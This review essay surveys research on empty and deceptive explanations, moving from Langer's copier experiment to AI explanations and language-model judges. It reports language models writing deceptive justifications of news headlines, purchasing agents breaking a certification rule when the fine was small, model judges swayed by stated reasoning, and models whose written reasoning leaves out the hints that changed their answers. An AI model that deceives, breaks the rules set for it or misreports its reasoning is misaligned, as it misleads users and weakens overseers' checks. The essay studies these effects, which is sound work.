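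Researchers need to check that listeners find the empty reason empty. Langer and colleagues reported no such check for the copier experiment. One could read the bare request to users of the same machine and ask what they think the stranger wants to do. The reason is empty for nearly everyone if 98 out of 100 say "make copies", but not if 30 say "scan something". These users should not be the ones asked for the favour, because the question might make them think about the wording.

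Studies also need a control of equal length. "Because I have to make copies" adds six words to the request, and so does "this one here by the door". If people comply equally often with both requests, within a margin, any advantage over the bare request probably comes from the extra words and not from the form of a reason.

The experiment should include requests of at least two sizes, assigned at random. For example, a stranger at a ticket machine could ask for either one minute or ten. The larger request tests the materials as well as the theory. If more people agree to give ten minutes when they hear the real reason than when they hear the empty one, the real reason is good enough to make a difference, and equal rates for one minute become informative. If the real reason never increases compliance more than the empty one, it may simply be a poor reason. Comparing the effect of content between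 the two request sizes takes a larger sample, though. To estimate the change in an effect as precisely as the effect itself, researchers need twice as many groups, with twice as many people in each.

Finally, researchers should measure behaviour as well as ratings. After a listener has stepped aside or refused, a second experimenter could ask how good the stranger's reason was. Some people who stepped aside may rate "I have to make copies" as a terrible reason, which would mean they noticed the content but it didn't affect what they did. If people rate the placebic reason and a real one alike, they either missed the content or saw no difference in quality. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from compliance rates alone, but they still need those rates, because ratings alone would suggest that content matters even to people whose behaviour it didn't change.

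### The approval gap

Letting a stranger use a copier is neither right nor wrong. An overseer, a person or a model whose task is to approve or check what an AI system does, can make mistakes. Consider an engineer who approves or refuses an AI system's requests to change files on a company's server. Some requests are sound, meaning that she would approve them if she knew all the relevant facts, and others are unsound. The useful measure of her work is the difference between two rates:

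Approval gap = approval rate for sound requests − approval rate for unsound requests

In this invented example, half the requests an overseer receives are sound. An overseer who approves or refuses every request approves sound and unsound ones at the same rate, so the gap between the two rates is zero. An experimenter can learn what reasons do by measuring this gap with and without reasons attached to the requests.

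| | Sound requests approved | Unsound requests approved | All requests approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| Reasons attached | 85% | 45% | 65% | 40 points |

Giving reasons raises the engineer's approval rate by 15 points, but she gets no better at telling sound requests from unsound ones. She only becomes more lenient, and now approves 50% more unsound requests than before.

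Leniency may still be worthwhile. If 900 of every 1,000 requests are sound, the engineer approves 135 more sound requests and 15 more unsound ones when reasons are attached. This does more good than harm unless an unsound approval is more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. But the engineer could have become more lenient without reading any reasons.

The meaning of an unchanged gap between an approver's rates for sound and unsound requests depends on the reasons given. Empty reasons can't be expected to widen the gap, because they contain nothing that could help her tell the requests apart. Real reasons should widen it if she weighs them, unless the reasons given for unsound requests are just as convincing. Ceilings also distort this measure. If she already approved 95% of sound requests and 55% of unsound ones, an effect that would otherwise add 15 points to each rate could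 raise the first only to 100%, while the second rose to 70%. The gap would then shrink from 40 points to 30.

To show that reasons leave the gap unchanged, an experimenter would need about 680 decisions in each of the four cells, given the rates in the table and a margin of 10 points, and more if the same overseer makes many of them. Unsound requests may also be rare. Studies of medical tests have the same problem with rare diseases, and the formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* divides the number of sick patients needed by the share of patients who are sick. By the same calculation, if one request in ten is unsound, the experimenter would need 6,800 requests with reasons and another 6,800 without to get 680 unsound ones in each group. She could save time by writing unsound requests herself, but an overseer who finds that half the requests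 she sees are unsound may read the reasons more suspiciously than she would at work.

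## Empty explanations from AI systems and the people who rely on them

Wiski, a website for practising mathematics, showed some of its users this reason: "Exercise X is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated." The students already knew that a program was choosing their exercises, so they learned nothing from this. An explanation that gives no information about why a machine produced its output is called placebic. Ooge, Kato and Verbert wrote this one for an experiment, reported in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, that compared it with a real explanation and with no explanation.

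Experiments like this one measure trust, reliance or both. Trust is what users report on a rating scale, and reliance is whether they follow the system's advice. A driver who complains about her satnav but takes every turn it suggests would score low on trust and high on reliance. The copier experiment recorded only what people did, so it had no counterpart to the trust ratings.

The stakes for the listener are also different. A person at the copier who accepted a poor reason lost a few minutes, but someone who accepts a poor explanation from an AI system may act on bad advice.

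### A meal planner and a maths website

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the three requests from the 1978 copier study to a phone app that plans meals. They chose a low-risk app to match the small favours asked at the copier. They knew of no earlier study of this kind. They quote another researcher, Weller, who worried that a company might "provide an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users".

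The 30 participants were Germans aged 22 to 43 with a background in IT, divided into three groups of 10. Each planned a day's meals for an imaginary mother, a nurse who wanted to lose a few kilos and whose least favorite food was salad. The app was a mock-up that gave everyone the same advice. For lunch it recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

One group saw no explanations, and another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group learned that the app used age, weight and height to calculate figures such as a minimum calorie intake, and saw the system's level of certainty for each recommendation.

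| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The presence effect on trust is 70 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance even with groups this small (Fisher's exact test, p = .005). More people claimed to understand the app after the empty explanations than after the real ones, but a difference of two people in groups of ten could easily be chance.

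The evidence on reliance is weaker. The increase from zero to four people choosing the salad has a p-value of .09. The real and placebic groups chose it equally often, but with 10 people in each, the 95% interval for the effect of content runs from −37 to +37 percentage points. Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests because the groups were small, and claimed only that placebic explanations may produce similar levels of trust.

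The wording of the explanations is a bigger problem than the sample size. The placebic text about the meals told users that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason is empty, but the promise of the best result gave users new information about the recommended salad. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three of the others said they knew the app promised a better result but didn't want to overrule her tastes. The promise appears in the paper's list of explanations, so the group without explanations presumably never saw it and may have passed over the salad for that reason. To test the empty clause, the researchers would have had to make the same promise to all three groups.

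Ooge and colleagues used a cleaner placebic sentence and got different results. They studied 37 students aged 13 to 18. After each of five exercises, a website recommended three more. It gave 12 students a real explanation, 12 the placebic one and 13 none. Students given the real explanation read that the exercise matched their level, and saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed.

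The students then rated their trust in the website, including its competence, its integrity and whether they would return. Their average ratings were higher with the real explanation than with the placebic one (p = .013) or no explanation (p = .014). The placebic explanation did not differ significantly from no explanation on any rating, and in this sample the students who saw it gave the lowest median scores for competence and integrity. These trust ratings show a content effect and no sign of a presence effect, as in Library B.

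The result was different for a single question about trusting the recommendations. A randomly chosen student from the real group would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen student from the placebic group only 33% of the time. This difference could also easily be due to chance, but it suggests that the result depends on how researchers ask about trust.

The website also recorded whether students took a recommended exercise or went back to the full list to pick their own. Students without an explanation took fewer recommendations than students with the placebic one (p = .039) or the real one (p = .007). The placebic explanation may therefore have increased reliance even though it had no measurable effect on trust.

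This result is fragile. The p-values come from one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value of .039. The comparison also seems to leave out some students. Dividing the reported test statistic by the reported effect size gives the product of the two group sizes. Here 72 / 0.727 = 99, which fits groups of 9 and 11 but not the 13 and 12 who took part. The full list of exercises had difficulty labels, and Ooge and colleagues suggest that students given no reason went there because the labels served as a kind of explanation.

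In their comments, students reacted differently to the same empty sentence. One was satisfied, commenting that the algorithm recommends the next exercise, "thus I trust the algorithm". Another complained that Wiski "just says calculated by the algorithm". Two students in the group without explanations praised the website for explaining its choices.

The two teams also give opposite advice. Eiband and colleagues thought a system might show new users a placebic explanation until it has enough data for a real one. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because it may make a website seem less honest, although the difference in integrity ratings behind that advice had a p-value of .143. Both teams want researchers to include a placebic group in studies of explanations.

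### Explanations that look wrong

Other researchers gave users explanations that seemed foolish instead of empty. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students watched what appeared to be a program label 40 photographs as cats or dogs. Some students also saw red boxes over the parts of each picture that had supposedly led to the answer. The boxes covered eyes, ears and snouts for one group, and background trees or patches of fur for another. The program was not real. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and decided which answers would be wrong, so that half the students saw 95% accuracy and half saw 70%.

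The students then looked at 50 new photographs and predicted whether the program would label each one correctly. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected it to fail more often than those who had seen meaningful boxes (p < .01) or no boxes (p < .001), although the program's accuracy did not differ between these three groups. When asked directly for a percentage, the students who had seen meaningless boxes again gave lower figures than those who had seen no boxes. Meaningful boxes did not raise students' expectations of the program compared with no boxes.

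Nourani and colleagues measured people's estimates of a program's accuracy, not their trust in it or reliance on it. Such an estimate probably affects both, but someone can think a program is right 80% of the time and still distrust it, or follow it out of laziness.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured both. Fidelity is how truthfully an explanation represents what the system did. The 286 participants who remained after exclusions imagined running a company's social media page and had to spot offensive tweets. Each person judged 15 tweets alone, then judged them again with a program's labels beside them. The program had three versions, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The last was trained on reversed labels, so it was nearly always wrong.

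The program explained its label for each tweet by highlighting four words. In the high-fidelity version, these were the words that mattered most to its decision, while in the low-fidelity version, the researchers picked them at random. To measure reliance, the researchers took the cases where a person had judged a tweet correctly on their own and the program had labeled it wrongly, and calculated how often the person switched to the program's label.

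| Program's accuracy | Explanation | Mean trust rating | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | Decisive words | 2.7 | 36% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | Decisive words | 2.6 | 12% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | Decisive words | 1.9 | 7% |

The program's accuracy affected trust more than any explanation did. No explanation raised trust, and random words significantly lowered it for the 76% program.

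With the 97% accurate program, people who saw no explanation trusted it most but were the least likely to follow its mistakes. Those who saw the decisive words trusted it less but followed its mistakes six times as often (36% compared with 6%). However, a program this accurate gives each person only about one wrong label to follow, so with roughly 32 people in each group, those percentages represent about 11 people and 2 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their measure of reliance ambiguous and highly variable, and ask others to validate it.

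Highlighting random words may have helped people who used the 76% program, perhaps because such a foolish explanation made them look again. When people had first misjudged a tweet in the same way as the program, they corrected the mistake in 19% of cases if the program highlighted random words, compared with 9% if it highlighted the decisive words and 5% if it highlighted nothing.

### Why the results disagree

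| Study | Poor explanation | Ratings, compared with no explanation | Reliance, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | Empty clause attached to a promise | Trust rose | Possibly rose |
| Ooge and colleagues | Empty sentence | No significant change | Possibly rose |
| Nourani and colleagues | Boxes over background and fur | Estimated accuracy fell | Not measured |
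| Papenmeier and colleagues | Random words | Trust fell or stayed the same | Mixed |

Much of the disagreement can be explained by what information each poor explanation gave the user. A box over a tree gives the user new and alarming information, that the program tells cats from dogs by looking at trees, so it isn't placebic. Randomly chosen words similarly suggest that a program that judges tweets relies on irrelevant words. Ooge and colleagues describe the boxes as placebo explanations and find it surprising that they lowered ratings, since the meal planner's empty explanations had raised them. But a user who thinks less of a program after seeing it rely on trees has paid attention to the explanation's content. The boxes are therefore evidence that content matters, and they cannot show whether the mere presence of an explanation has an effect.

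The studies also differed in how much attention they demanded. Nourani and colleagues had students rate the quality of 40 sets of boxes in a row, to make sure they looked at them. People planning a day's meals could skim a sentence and tap the next button. If empty explanations work mainly on people who aren't paying attention, as Langer's theory holds, one would expect to find the effect in the meal-planning study.

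Users could also check some answers more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows a cat, so the students could judge the program by its mistakes, and an explanation added little unless it was disturbing. Few people can tell whether a particular lunch will help a nurse lose five kilos, so users of the app have to rely on other signs, including whether its advice sounds reasoned.

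None of this explains why the results on trust differed between the meal planner and the maths website, since both used the same kind of sentence on matters the user couldn't easily check. The promise of the best result may have raised trust in the meal planner. Students on the maths website also read the same empty sentence after each of five exercises, so they had several chances to notice that it was empty. But with 10 to 13 people in each group, chance alone could explain the difference.

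### False explanations from a language model

All these explanations were short, and the researchers wrote them or designed the program that produced them. A language model can write a fluent and specific justification for almost any claim, including a false one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such justifications in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that newer ones had long surpassed when the study appeared.

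The researchers gave GPT-3 true and false news headlines and had it complete both "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for each, so it argued for the wrong answer as often as for the right one. They then ranked and checked the results, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The experiment therefore shows what selected explanations can do, which is more relevant to propaganda than to ordinary model errors.

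The 589 participants each saw 20 headlines. They rated how true each headline was from 1 to 5, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their rating. About half saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and the rest also saw an explanation.

| | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong label on belief | −1.72 | +0.71 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | −0.72 | +0.32 |

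On a five-point scale, these are large shifts. The bare label produced most of the effect, and adding the explanation made the effect 40 to 45% larger. Danry and colleagues did not test a placebic explanation, such as "This is false because our system has classified it as false", so the second row of the table is the sum of the presence effect and the content effect.

The researchers also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison. They suggest the difference arises because falsehoods are more novel and more emotional. It may also arise because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move when the AI agrees with them, so even a good honest explanation can't change their rating by much.

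An earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), details a test of content. The researchers sorted the explanations by logical validity, counting an explanation as valid if the headline's label must be right whenever the explanation is true. For instance, to support the headline "Newsmax plans expansion to capitalize on Trump support, anger at Fox News", GPT-3 wrote that the network had been a vocal supporter of Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. This explanation is invalid because both claims could be true of a network with no plans to expand. Like the stranger's cello-playing sister, an invalid explanation gives the listener new information that doesn't settle the matter.

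Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation didn't support the label (p = .02), which is about as much as a deceptive explanation had raised it. Some participants must have noticed that the conclusion didn't follow from the explanation.

The result for true headlines is less encouraging. A deceptive explanation of a true headline argues that the headline is false, so people who notice that its logic is invalid should believe the headline more. The estimate was −0.31, which would mean they believed it less, but it isn't significant (p = .13) and may be noise. The evidence that bad logic protects people therefore comes only from false headlines.

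Danry and colleagues looked for other kinds of protection and found little. People who did well on a test of resisting hasty answers were no less affected by wrong verdicts. When a false headline came with a deceptive explanation, people who claimed to know more about the topic believed the headline more. Participants who said they trusted AI were more likely to accept a wrong label, but their trust did not significantly change how much an explanation added to the label's effect.

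The researchers ran a second experiment with trivia, and one of their examples shows how hard it is to write such materials. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and their deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so a participant persuaded by this explanation would have been right. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

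The published paper also cites Folkes's copier experiments as evidence that explanations can influence people even when they aren't very informative. Folkes had argued nearly the opposite, that people respond to the content of a reason.

### Checking a machine's scores

Supporters of AI explanations often argue that explanations make it easier for overseers to catch a system's mistakes. A manager who can see why a program gave a job applicant a low score can compare its reasons with the applicant's CV. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this argument on 218 people, 40% of whom had experience as recruiters. They collected the data in 2022.

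Each participant read six CVs for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each CV came with a program's suitability score from 0 to 100%, and participants then gave their own score. The program's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each of five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the program's score.

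The charts for the wrong scores also contained errors, which the researchers meant people to notice. In one chart, a bar showed that the applicant's final grade had counted heavily against him, but anyone who checked his CV would see that the grade was above average.

People noticed the wrong scores, moving an average of 27 points away from them, compared with 15 points away from the accurate ones. They also reported that the inaccurate scores were further from what they had expected, and this surprise accounted for part of the extra correction. People who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw only the number (p = .003), but the charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate.

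This is the opposite of what an explanation should do for an overseer, but the effect is small. Seeing a chart correlated at −.17 with how much people corrected wrong scores, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. The result also comes from an exploratory analysis, and the paper overstates its statistical strength by reporting p < .001 for the interaction between charts and accuracy, when the printed F(1, 216) of 7.40 corresponds to a p-value of about .007.

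Seeing a chart had almost no correlation with how much people trusted the program (−.04). But the charts made people feel they understood the program better, with an average rating of 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 without charts. A company that tested these charts with a questionnaire would have learned that users liked to see the program's reasoning and trusted it no more than before, but would have missed that they were correcting fewer of its errors.

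Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that having an explanation may have mattered more than its content. Their experiment can't show this, because every chart had content. A chart with several bars pointing the wrong way gives a reader several apparent reasons to accept a low score. Someone who glanced at it and thought "poor grade, weak English" would have been misled by the content, much as GPT-3's readers were. Adding a group who read only that the program had calculated the score from the CV would have separated the two possibilities.

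The researchers dropped ten people who gave the wrong answer when asked whether they had seen charts. This is a common precaution, but real workforces include people who overlook explanations, so the effect across a whole office might be smaller.

### Checking a language model's answers

Language models usually explain their answers, whether or not the user wants an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes how people use these explanations. The researchers first had people think aloud while reading a model's responses, and found that explanations, inconsistencies within them, and sources influenced whether people relied on an answer. A larger, preregistered experiment then measured the effects.

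Explanations made people rely on the model more, including when its answer was wrong. Inconsistencies could reduce this overreliance. Readers can notice that a model has contradicted itself without knowing the right answer, so an inconsistency is a useful warning to people who can't otherwise check the answer.

Random highlights on tweets and invalid arguments from GPT-3 may both have served as warnings to some users that the system was unreliable. A placebic explanation can't do this, because it contains no claim that could prove inconsistent, irrelevant or false. "The model calculated this" could accompany a right answer or a wrong one equally well. A detailed explanation with a visible flaw may therefore be more useful than an empty one to a person whose job is to catch errors, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

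It is hard to measure how much a checker depends on explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) sets out two conditions for a fair test. One is that the explanation must be consequential, which it isn't if people can solve the problem themselves. The researchers therefore asked participants whether they knew the answer immediately, and asked those who did to write it down before seeing the model's answer. By this standard, the photographs of cats and dogs were a poor test of whether explanations help people judge answers.

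The model also has to be wrong fairly often. If it is nearly perfect, people who accept every answer do well, and all kinds of explanation seem to work. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. A careless checker who approves everything makes the right decision in 95% of cases. A careful one who approves 90% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones makes the right decision in 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 80% = 89.5% of cases. The careless checker makes more correct decisions despite having an approval gap of zero, compared with 70 points for the careful one. If only correct decisions were counted, any explanation that led people to approve everything would look like an improvement.

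One kind of explanation in that study was a reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the text the model generates while it works towards an answer. Participants in this condition read the question, the predicted answer and the trace, judged whether the answer was correct, and rated their confidence, their trust and the helpfulness of the explanation. Collecting both judgments and ratings made it possible to measure reliance separately from trust, which the older experiments often failed to do.

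A trace is informative to someone who follows it, but a checker who scrolls through a long one without reading it learns only that the model produced a lot of text before it answered. For that checker, the trace is close to a placebic explanation. The Wiski students differed in the same way over a single sentence. One student in the group that received real explanations, which consisted of a few lines and a chart, admitted, "I didn't really read the explanation."

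## Language models as recipients and judges of reasons

Language models receive explanations as well as giving them. Users attach reasons to their requests, and developers use model judges, which are language models that grade the answers or actions of other models. Three questions about models and reasons are easy to run together, but each needs its own kind of experiment:

- Does a model carry out an ordinary request more often when the request comes with an empty reason?
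- Does a model judge grade an answer higher because someone has attached reasoning to it?
- Are the reasons a model states the ones that produced its answer?

### Ordinary requests

Searches up to October 2026 found no experiment comparing how often models comply with harmless requests that come with no reason, an empty reason or a real reason. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasion raised compliance in three recent models, but it used requests that models ought to refuse.

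Choosing the request is part of the difficulty. A model will agree to nearly every harmless request, such as summarising an email, so a ceiling effect would hide any benefit of a reason. Requests for an exception to a policy can have the opposite problem. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) describes models that refused exceptions almost uniformly, even when flour cost one cent more than the limit a friend had set for buying it. A workable request would fall between these extremes. For example, an employee could ask an assistant that manages the queue for a shared printer to let her go before a colleague "because I have to print something". The researcher would need many such scenarios, since running one request a thousand times would measure the effect of only one sentence.

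Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran the nearest thing to a placebic test on language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 saw 60 forecasts that a program had made of a household's weekly electricity use, along with the input data, the program's overall accuracy and each input's contribution to the forecast. The models judged how far off each forecast was, choosing from four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In some trials they also read a written explanation of the forecast. In others they read an explanation of a different week's forecast, which the researchers call a placebo.

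| | Judgments | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Placebo explanation | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Real explanation | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence, but their data don't establish this. The real explanation raised confidence significantly (p = .002), while the placebo's estimated effect was about three fifths as large and just missed significance (p = .051). The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly (p = .12), but that doesn't show that they worked equally well, just as the 1978 data didn't show this for the two reasons given at the copier.

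The labels are also misleading. An explanation of the wrong week isn't placebic, because it gives the model new information that doesn't apply to the forecast at hand. The real explanation is closer to placebic, because it mostly restates in prose the figures that the model can already see. Comparing it with no explanation therefore gives something like a presence effect, an increase of 0.14 points in confidence. But in another experiment with the same task, the same comparison gave an increase of 0.11 points that was far from significant (p = .62), although that analysis also corrected for more comparisons. In any case, these experiments measured accuracy and confidence, not whether the models would agree to a request they could refuse.

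There is better evidence that models respond to content. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. State regulation required environmentally certified vendors, but the cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the models were told only about the requirement, ten of the twelve always chose a certified vendor. The researchers then added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%.

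The possible fine only equals the saving from breaking the rule, and the company probably won't have to pay it, so a model that weighs the two will buy from the cheaper vendor. A model that merely counted reasons would have become more obedient, because the fine looks like an extra reason to comply.

### Contradicting a model

A language model that gives way when a user contradicts its answer offers a rough counterpart of compliance. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged them with a different answer taken from another model. The original answer was right in about half the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest. Each challenge included all, about half or none of the other model's reasoning.

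| Challenge | Adopted overall | Adopted when right | Adopted when the original was right | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 24% | 32% | 16% | 15 points |
| Half the reasoning | 43% | 52% | 34% | 18 points |
| All the reasoning | 56% | 66% | 45% | 21 points |
| "The answer should be C" | 85% | 93% | 76% | 17 points |

Adding the full reasoning more than doubled the share of challenges the models accepted. The models became somewhat better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, but they also abandoned correct answers almost three times as often.

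More surprisingly, the last row shows that a flat assertion with no reasoning persuaded the models more often than a full argument did. This doesn't mean that giving reasons makes models harder to persuade, because the challenges differed in other ways. The first three included instructions to assess some reasoning and take the model's own earlier analysis into account, but the assertion didn't. Even the answer-only challenge included an instruction to assess "the following reasoning", although only a letter followed. None of the challenges gave an empty reason, such as "The answer should be C because C is correct", so the results can't separate the effect of having a reason from the effect of what the reason says.

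The quality of the argument did matter. Kim and Khashabi had another model score 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. Arguments in successful challenges scored 0.9 points higher than the original on average, and those in failed challenges scored 2.6 points lower. However, because the scorer was also a model, it may have been influenced by the same superficial features as the models it was scoring.

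Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, compared kinds of reasons more directly. They tested 16 versions of recent models on 20 counterintuitive probability problems, adding a user's wrong opinion to each problem. A wrong answer without a reason reduced accuracy by an average of 11% relative to its original level. The reduction was 7% when the researchers added a fallacious justification of their own, and 34% when they used a wrong solution that one of the models had produced earlier.

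If models responded to the mere presence of a reason, the homemade fallacy should have misled them more than the bare answer did. It seems to have misled them slightly less (7% against 11%), although with 20 problems the difference may be noise. The model-written solutions misled them far more, but they may also have ended in different wrong answers from those used in the other two conditions. A strong model's mistake may be more tempting than one the researchers chose, whatever reasoning comes with it.

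### How to test a model judge

Researchers test a model judge for bias by changing something that should not affect its verdict and checking whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) sets out the usual method. The judge reads a question and two answers, A and B, and prefers A. The researchers then alter B without improving it, for example by adding a made-up citation, and ask again. An unbiased judge should still prefer A. The judge's robustness is measured by the share of verdicts that stay the same. The same method can test whether verdicts are affected by length, a confident tone or the opinion of a supposed majority.

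The test needs a control because a judge may give different verdicts when it reads the same pair twice. If 10% of verdicts change on a second reading and 15% change after the researchers add a citation, the citation accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

Edits meant to change only the form of an answer can easily change more than that. A longer answer may be clearer, and a citation would be a real reason to believe an answer if the source existed. A judge that can't look up the source has to decide how far to trust the citation. Being swayed by a false citation is therefore a different failure from being swayed by an empty sentence, just as a false reason at the copier differs from a placebic one.

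An early paper on biases in language-model judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reports a preference for longer answers, even when they are no clearer or more accurate. *Justice or Prejudice?* adds that judges may overlook logical errors in an answer's reasoning and consider only its conclusion. A judge that does this is responding to neither the content of the reasons nor their form.

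Seeing the reasoning can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had language models judge whether answers were correct, with or without the reasoning behind them. Weak judges, such as the small model Qwen3-8B, passed more answers when they saw the reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, some of these judges passed nearly every answer. That would be reasonable if nearly every answer were right, but the pass rate also rose on a set where half the answers were wrong.

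One example was a question about the girl in "21 Guns", a song by Green Day. The answering model first placed the song on the wrong album, and everything after that was consistent with the mistake. A judge that checks only whether each step follows from the one before will find nothing wrong, because catching the mistake requires knowing which album the song is on. Such a judge is still attending closely to content, unlike Langer's mindless listener.

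*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the picture, the question and the answer fixed and changed only the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as text written to persuade them. The control conditions suggest that the shift depended partly on whether the explanation supported that particular answer, which would mean its content mattered. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an AI agent's stated reasoning can change a judge's verdict even when the agent's actions stay the same.

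### Leniency and discrimination

A judge that passes more wrong answers may have become more lenient, or it may have become worse at telling right from wrong. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* separates the two with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. The theory assumes that the judge forms an impression of how good each answer is and passes those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the judge more lenient. Its ability to discriminate is the distance between its typical impressions of sound and unsound answers:

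d′ = z(approval rate for sound answers) − z(approval rate for unsound answers)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

In another experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, explanations made the two models worse at telling reliable forecasts from unreliable ones, which were produced by distorting the input data. Without explanations, the models accepted 95.0% of the reliable forecasts and 70.0% of the unreliable ones. With explanations, they accepted 98.3% and 85.0%. The gap between the two rates fell from 25 points to about 13, and the models rejected half as many unreliable forecasts.

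The researchers describe this as a loss of ability to flag unreliable predictions. But a calculation from their published rates gives:

Without explanations: d′ = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12

With explanations: d′ = 2.13 − 1.04 = 1.09

By this measure, the models distinguished reliable from unreliable forecasts about as well with explanations as without them, but were more lenient with them. The approval gap shrank because the models already approved nearly all the reliable forecasts, so those approvals had little room to rise. The estimate is rough because the models wrongly rejected only six reliable forecasts without explanations and four with them. The same calculation on Kim and Khashabi's averages gives a d′ of 0.50 for challenges without reasoning and 0.54 for challenges with full reasoning, so reasoning mostly made those models more willing to accept a challenge too.

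The practical damage is the same however one measures it, but the remedy may differ. A developer can correct a lenient judge by raising the threshold for approval, but fixing one that can't discriminate requires better information or a better model.

### What reduces the bias

Changing a judge's prompt can greatly reduce its bias or make it worse. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two summaries written by the same language model. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of program. Across five judges, the labels moved between 29% and 51% of verdicts towards the summary that the label favoured. Requiring the judge to set out its evidence before giving a verdict reduced the bias most. Prompting for structured step-by-step reasoning increased the bias in every judge, and in one the shift reached 71%. Reasoning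 may have given these judges more opportunity to build a case for the label.

Other results look more favourable to reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reasoned before answering were more robust to every bias tested than judges that answered at once. Those that answered at once did especially badly when the researchers varied the length of the answers, averaging about 74% consistency. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason are still biased by authority, majority opinion, the order of the answers and distracting material. These findings are compatible, since a bias can shrink without disappearing. They don't support a general rule that more reasoning makes a better judge, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* suggests that what the judge reasons about, and when, matters more than how much it reasons.

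Kim and Khashabi also showed models the two conflicting answers side by side and asked which was more accurate. Seven of the eight models chose the challenging answer less often than when a user raised it as an objection. The approval gap was about 25 points, wider than for any of the challenges in conversation. A user who disagrees with a model may therefore do better to open a new session and ask it to compare the two answers.

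There is less evidence on training. The gains from reasoning before answering depend partly on how developers trained the models to reason, but training a model to reason is different from training a judge to ignore an empty rationale.

### Stated reasons and operative reasons

A model's explanation of its answer may be a plausible guess, the same weakness that Nisbett and Wilson found in people's explanations. Researchers get around this by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they assume that the hint influenced it and check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint.

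Chen and colleagues used this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Thought Branches* (2025) summarises their finding and an earlier one by Turpin and colleagues as showing that a hint can change a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions the hint.

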